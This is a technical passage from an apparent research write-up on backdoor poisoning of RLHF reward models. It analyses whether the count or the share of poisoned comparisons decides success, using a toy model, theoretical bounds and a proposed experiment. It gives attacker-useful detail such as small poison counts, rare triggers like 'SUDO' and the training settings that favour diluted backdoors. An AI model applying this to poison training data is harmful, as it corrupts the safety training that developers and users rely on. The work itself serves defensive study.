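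No published study seems to have tested a backdoor in a reward model with more than 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr called for experiments with larger models in 2023, but later work on poisoned reward models has used small ones. *SAFER* used models of up to 3 billion parameters in 2025, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reused Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter model in 2026.

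## Whether the share or the number of poisoned comparisons matters

Rando and Tramèr reversed most of a reward model's rankings when the trigger was present by poisoning 212 of about 42,500 comparisons. With ten times as much honest data, an attacker might still need 212 if the number matters, or might need 2,120 if the share does. No experiment on reward models has settled this. A model simple enough to solve by hand suggests that either answer can be right, depending on how long training runs, whether it penalises large weights and how strongly the honest comparisons counteract the backdoor.

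### A reward model with one weight

This model is only an illustration, and its settings are made up. Every comparison has a safe answer and a harmful one. Without the trigger, the safe answer leads by a margin *g*. The trigger gives the harmful answer *w* extra points, so the lead shrinks to *g* − *w*, and the ranking reverses when *w* exceeds *g*. Training starts with *w* at zero. Let *g* be 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the safe answer. (Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model agreed with annotators about that often.)

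If no honest comparison contains the trigger, only poisoned comparisons move *w*. Each one raises it by

$$\Delta w = s\,\sigma(g - w)$$

where *s* is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The push is strongest at the start and fades as the model learns to fit the poison.

Suppose training makes one pass over the data. Adding up many small pushes from *m* poisoned comparisons gives

$$w + e^{\,w-g} - e^{-g} = s\,m, \qquad \text{so the ranking reverses at} \qquad m = \frac{g + 1 - e^{-g}}{s}$$

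With *s* = 0.01, that is about 163 poisoned comparisons. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, because extra honest comparisons only add training steps that don't change *w*.

A developer might instead train for a fixed number of steps, drawing comparisons at random. The share of poisoned comparisons then matters, because the expected number of exposures is the number of draws multiplied by that share. With 42,500 draws, 212 poisoned comparisons produce about 212 exposures in a dataset of 42,500, but only about 21 in a dataset of 425,000.

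The share also matters if training runs until it reaches the lowest possible average loss plus a penalty of (*L*/2)*w*². For a dataset of *N* comparisons, the slope is zero when

$$L\,w = \frac{m}{N}\,\sigma(g - w)$$

The number of poisoned comparisons, *m*, affects *w* only through their share of the dataset, *m*/*N*. With *L* = 0.001 and *g* = 1, a share of 0.5% gives a *w* of about 1.68, which reverses the ranking, while 0.05% gives about 0.33, which doesn't. The threshold is a share of 2*Lg*, or 0.2% in this example.

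| How training runs | *w* from 212 poisoned, dataset of 42,500 | *w* from 212 poisoned, dataset of 425,000 | Poison needed to reverse, 42,500 | Poison needed to reverse, 425,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no penalty | 1.23 | 1.23 | 163 | 163 |
| 42,500 random draws, no penalty | 1.23 | 0.15 | 163 | 1,630 |
| To the optimum, with the penalty | 1.68 | 0.33 | 85 | 850 |

The first and last rows are more closely related than they look. If one-pass training includes the penalty, each comparison shrinks *w* by a fraction *sL*, or one part in 100,000. This has little effect over 42,500 comparisons but a large one over 425,000. With 212 poisoned comparisons, *w* reaches about 1.02 in the smaller dataset, which is just enough, and 0.33 in the larger one. So under the same training procedure, the threshold could look like a constant count across small datasets and become a constant rate in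 larger ones.

The result also depends on how the developer writes the penalty. If the loss is a sum over comparisons instead of an average, and the penalty keeps a fixed strength λ, the optimum satisfies λ*w* = *m*σ(*g* − *w*), which again does not contain the dataset size.

Baumgärtner and colleagues made one pass over each of their two datasets, and Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for one pass at a constant learning rate, so their runs most resemble the first row, though only roughly. The one-weight model treats a repeated poisoned comparison as equal to a new one, but Rando and Tramèr's two-pass policy experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Many developers also use an optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. A weight that rarely receives a gradient may then move further each time it does, which would help a diluted backdoor.

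### When honest comparisons push back

In most of the constant-count fine-tuning experiments, the clean data was mainly harmless instructions that had little to do with the backdoor. But in a harmlessness dataset, nearly every clean comparison trains the reward model to rank answers in the order that the backdoor has to reverse. Enlarging that dataset is therefore more like adding refusals to the fine-tuning data than adding recipes and maths problems.

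This could raise the threshold in two ways, and the one-weight model gives a feel for both.

More honest data might make the reward model more confident, raising its margin *g*. Under one-pass training, raising the margin from 1 to 3 points (from a 73% preference to 95%) raises the number of poisoned comparisons needed from 163 to 395. But the margin should stop growing once it matches how often annotators agree with each other. If they agree only about three times in four, a well-fitted model shouldn't be 95% sure, however much honest data it is trained on.

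The other possibility is that honest prompts partly activate whatever internal feature the model uses to detect the trigger. Suppose the activation is 1 when the trigger is present, and on ordinary prompts varies around zero with a typical size of ε. An honest comparison with activation *a* then has its margin shifted by *aw*. Training corrects this by pushing *w* back, and the correction is itself proportional to *a*, since that is how much *w* affects this comparison. Averaged over honest comparisons, the push is about

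$$\sigma'(g)\,\varepsilon^2\,w \approx 0.2\,\varepsilon^2\,w$$

This has the same form as the penalty, with *L* replaced by 0.2ε². The honest data therefore act like a penalty on the backdoor even though none of them contains the trigger. How much that matters depends very strongly on ε:

| Typical activation on honest prompts | Equivalent penalty *L* | Poisoning rate needed at the optimum | Honest comparisons before the push adds up |
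|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.39% | about 51,000 |
| 1% | 0.00002 | 0.004% | about 5.1 million |

With 10% activation, an attacker would need to poison nearly 1,700 of 425,000 comparisons if the developer trained to the optimum. With 1% activation, the same dataset would offer almost no protection in a single pass, and the attacker would again need about 163. A rare trigger could therefore eliminate the difference between harmlessness data and unrelated instructions. "SUDO" at the end of a prompt probably activates very little on honest data, while an ordinary English sentence shares its words and meaning with many honest prompts. Nobody has measured this activation, ε, in a reward model.

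There is good evidence that unpoisoned comparisons can affect a backdoor even when they don't contain its trigger. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model during supervised fine-tuning, using an ordinary sentence as the trigger. They then trained the model with DPO on unpoisoned harmlessness comparisons. Even when 4% of the refusals (180 examples) had been poisoned, the attack success rate after DPO was 0%.

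But the clean comparisons in that experiment came last, and the order of training matters a lot. When clean and poisoned comparisons are randomly mixed, the model keeps training on poison until the end. In the closest test of a mixture, Souly and colleagues planted a German backdoor in GPT-3.5, and a hundredfold increase in English answers barely changed the amount of poison needed. If reward models behaved similarly, adding more clean comparisons would make little difference.

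Baumgärtner and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their attack needed at least twice as many poisoned comparisons on the larger dataset, which was eight times the size of the other. If that number grows as a power of the dataset size, the exponent would be at least one third. However, the two datasets differ in much more than size, and the attack used no rare trigger.

For a rare trigger and a single training pass, the number of poisoned comparisons needed seems more likely to stay constant than to grow in proportion to the honest data, at least over a tenfold increase in that data. An attacker who used "SUDO" against 425,000 comparisons would probably need closer to 212 poisoned comparisons than 2,120. This estimate is inferred from supervised fine-tuning and a toy model, and it becomes less reliable with longer training, stronger penalties or a more ordinary trigger.

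### What the theories prove

Theorists have studied poisoned comparisons and triggers separately. In most of their results, the required number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset, but these results usually rely on an assumption that already makes such growth likely.

Kusaka and colleagues look for the fewest label flips that make a reward model learn a chosen set of scores. In their main analysis, the underlying language model is frozen and only the final layer trains, so the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let *x* be the difference between two answers' features, and let ζ be the attacker's change to the probability that the label favours the first answer. Any set of changes works if

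$$\sum_i \zeta_i\,x_i = \sum_i \left(\text{target}_i - \text{original}_i\right)x_i$$

where "target" and "original" are the label probabilities in some attack already known to work and in the honest data. There is one equation for each feature. When comparisons greatly outnumber features, many different sets of flips satisfy all the equations, and the cheapest can be much smaller than the attacker's first idea. The paper's lower bound comes from projecting the original attack onto the directions that the features can express. On synthetic data, this bound and an approximate upper bound were about a factor of three to four apart.

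Kusaka and colleagues then used the method to trim RLHFPoison, the attack that makes answers longer, starting from 5% flipped labels. With Phi-3.5-mini as the language model, the results were:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Flips before trimming | Flips after trimming | Increase in answer length, before and after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | about 3,700 | about 3,200 | 44% → 40% |
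| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 8,040 | about 5,600 | 55% → 27% |

The method saved a larger share of the flips in the larger dataset, as the theory predicts, but the attack also lost half its effect there, which makes the saving less impressive. A third dataset had only 3,820 comparisons, and a fifth of them were held out for testing. All three of the paper's language models had more features than this dataset had training comparisons, and the method saved no flips.

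The equation implies that, for fixed target scores, the number of flips an attacker needs eventually grows in proportion to the dataset. If a developer doubles the dataset by adding comparisons of the same kind, the right-hand side doubles. Each flip can add only a limited amount to the left-hand side, so the attacker needs about twice as many flips. The minimum share can still fall when a better choice of flips becomes available. A trigger could avoid this growth if the target scores differed from the honest ones only on a fixed number of comparisons.

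The theorems also assume that the attacker can adjust label probabilities continuously and that the developer minimises the expected loss. When one person judges each pair, each label probability can only be 0 or 1, so Kusaka and colleagues had to round their solutions. When the developer trains the whole language model, more than one set of scores may minimise the loss, and the guarantees become weaker.

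Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who adds comparisons and can choose the feature difference in each one. They prove upper bounds on how many comparisons this attacker needs, and the bounds grow in proportion to the existing dataset under both RLHF and DPO. These bounds are very loose. For a target reward with weights of length 1, one of the RLHF bounds is more than seven poisoned comparisons for every existing one, or over 300,000 for a dataset of 42,500. This bound proves that an attack exists with at most that many comparisons, but it doesn't help in guessing whether 212 would be enough.

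A lower bound would be more useful to a defender, and for DPO there is one:

$$n \ge 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2 \times 0.28}\left(\lVert\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{start}}\rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon}\right)^2\right\rceil - N$$

Here the θs are the parameters of the attacker's target policy and of the starting policy, λ is the strength of the penalty and ε is a tolerance. The bound subtracts the size of the existing dataset, *N*, as if every honest comparison might already be helping the attacker. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 between the two policies and a negligible tolerance, the bound is about 360 − *N*, which is useless for any dataset with more than 360 comparisons. As the dataset grows, the DPO upper bound rises and the lower bound falls, so the true requirement could rise, fall or stay flat between them.

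Nika and colleagues' result for an empty dataset may be more informative about rare triggers. With no honest data, the attacker only has to overcome the penalty, and λ|*w*|²/0.28 comparisons are enough to teach the reward weights *w*. If honest comparisons never activate a trigger feature, and the poisoned pairs differ only in that feature, the honest data don't affect the weight on the trigger. The same formula then applies, and the number of poisoned comparisons it gives doesn't depend on the number of honest ones.

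This result agrees with the one-weight model and has the same weakness, because Nika and colleagues sum the loss over comparisons and keep the penalty fixed. If the developer averages the loss instead, the equivalent λ grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and so does the number of poisoned comparisons needed.

The two theories with explicit triggers concern classifiers. Under Seddik and Seddik's formula, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share of poisoned data. Suppose a classifier is 93% accurate on clean inputs and the trigger is five times as large as the data's ordinary variation in the trigger's direction. By their approximation for a model that learns a trigger-detecting feature, an attack then succeeds half the time when about 0.22% of all the training data is poisoned. That is 22 examples out of 10,000, or 220 out of 100,000. To keep the count at 22 in the larger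 dataset, the attacker would have to make the trigger about 1.8 times as strong. An attacker can do that with a patch of pixels, but it is less clear what strengthening a text trigger such as "SUDO" would mean.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, allow the trigger to be stronger in the training data than it is at test time. They study linear classifiers in which the number of features grows along with the number of examples. For squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the model's learned sensitivity to the trigger is approximately

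$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\,\alpha}{B + C\,\alpha^2}$$

where α is the strength of the trigger in training. The sensitivity peaks and then falls, because a poisoned example with a very strong trigger is so easy to classify that it stops affecting the model. The pattern also appeared in an image-recognition network with 5% poisoned data, averaged over 25 runs.

When poison is rare, *A* and *C* are both proportional to its share of the data. At a fixed trigger strength, cutting the share by a factor of ten cuts the sensitivity by a factor of about ten. If the attacker picks the best strength for each share, the sensitivity peaks at *A*/(2√(*BC*)). This peak is proportional to the square root of the share, so the same cut reduces it by a factor of only about 3.2. Dilution therefore weakens this attack even when the attacker adapts to it. This conclusion comes from the formula. The image experiment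 tested the peak at only one poisoning rate, so it didn't test dilution.

Neither theory can rule out that a constant number of poisoned comparisons is enough to backdoor a reward model trained in one pass, whatever the size of the dataset. Both theories express the amount of poison as a share and describe a model that has already reached the minimum of an average loss, as in the last row of the one-weight table. Neither takes into account the number of updates made during training.

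Their treatment of the trigger's direction carries over better. Flynn and colleagues show that a trigger works best in the direction in which honest data vary least, because the classifier has little other information there to offset it. This is the role of ε in the one-weight model. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, because it measures the trigger relative to the ordinary variation in its direction. Their commentary on the formula, however, states this relationship backwards.

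### An experiment that could decide

No published study appears to have trained reward models while independently varying the number of poisoned comparisons and the dataset size. Souly and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that earlier attacks on preference data had not examined how the mixture of clean and poisoned data affects success. In later work, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) varied the poisoning rate in only one set of harmlessness comparisons, and the DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* used a single rate of 10%. The closest experiment is the grid of 161 runs in *SilentCall*, but those runs used supervised fine-tuning and varied the amount of clean data only fourfold.

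A suitable grid would quadruple the dataset at each step and double the poison:

| Poisoned comparisons | 10,000 honest | 40,000 honest | 160,000 honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| 400 | 4% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 800 | 8% | 2% | 0.5% |

The percentages are approximate poisoning rates. If the number of poisoned comparisons determines the attack's success, triggered accuracy should be about the same across each row. If the rate determines it, accuracy should match along the diagonals, for example at 50, 200 and 800 poisoned comparisons, which are all about 0.5% of their datasets. The grid needs counts below 200 because the smallest number Rando and Tramèr tested already reversed most rankings. If the grid started there, the attack might succeed in every cell, and the results wouldn't show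 whether dilution weakens it.

The honest comparisons should all come from one source, with each smaller dataset contained in the next larger one. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem with comparing HH-RLHF and SHP. Anthropic's harmlessness data is too small for the right-hand column, but its combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 160,800 comparisons, is just large enough. All three datasets would need the same proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so that they differed only in size.

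Training length should be tested separately, because the one-weight model predicts opposite results for one pass and for a fixed number of steps. The main runs should make one pass with the same batch size, learning rate and schedule shape. A second set should use 160,000 random draws for every dataset, so that the smallest gets about sixteen passes and the largest about one. A third set could repeat each honest comparison in the small dataset sixteen times while showing each poisoned one once. These runs would have as many updates and poison exposures as one pass over the large dataset, but far fewer distinct honest comparisons, so any difference in results between them and that pass would come from the variety of the honest data.

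The experiment also needs a trigger for which dilution should work. One candidate is a word that already appears in 1% of honest prompts, or 100, 400 and 1,600 prompts in the three datasets. If annotators choose the same answer three times out of four, the vote-counting formula for clean counterexamples predicts a tie at 50, 200 and 800 added comparisons, which fall exactly on a diagonal of the grid. If the number of poisoned comparisons needed didn't grow even for this trigger, we could conclude little from a flat result for "SUDO".

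Each reward model should start from a language model that has never trained on the poison, because earlier exposure can reduce the number of poisoned comparisons needed. In Sanderson and colleagues' DPO experiments, the smallest Qwen model needed 2% poisoned comparisons, or about 850, to reach a 100% attack success rate when the fine-tuning data was clean. When the fine-tuning data included about 22 poisoned examples, 1% was enough.

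Single runs near the threshold are nearly worthless, as the spread between seeds in *SilentCall* showed. Each seed should also draw a fresh set of comparisons to poison, since that choice alone made a large difference in *Pick Your Poison*. With five seeds, the grid and its unpoisoned controls require 105 one-pass runs per trigger, fewer than *SilentCall* needed.

Researchers could then estimate the poison count at which each dataset reaches, say, 50% of a full reversal. A fixed level of triggered accuracy would be a worse target, because larger datasets produce more accurate reward models and so change how far accuracy can fall. The thresholds can be summarised as

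$$m_{\text{threshold}} = k\,N^{\,b}$$

where *b* = 0 means a constant count and *b* = 1 a constant rate. If each threshold is known to within about 30%, comparing the smallest and largest datasets would pin down *b* to within about 0.13. That is precise enough to tell a constant count from square-root growth, and either from a constant rate. With only a fourfold range of sizes, the uncertainty would double.

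Finally, a few cells should be repeated with the weight penalty switched off. If *b* is near zero without the penalty and higher with it, a developer could make large datasets harder to poison by changing one training setting, though the reward model would probably learn less from rare but honest comparisons.
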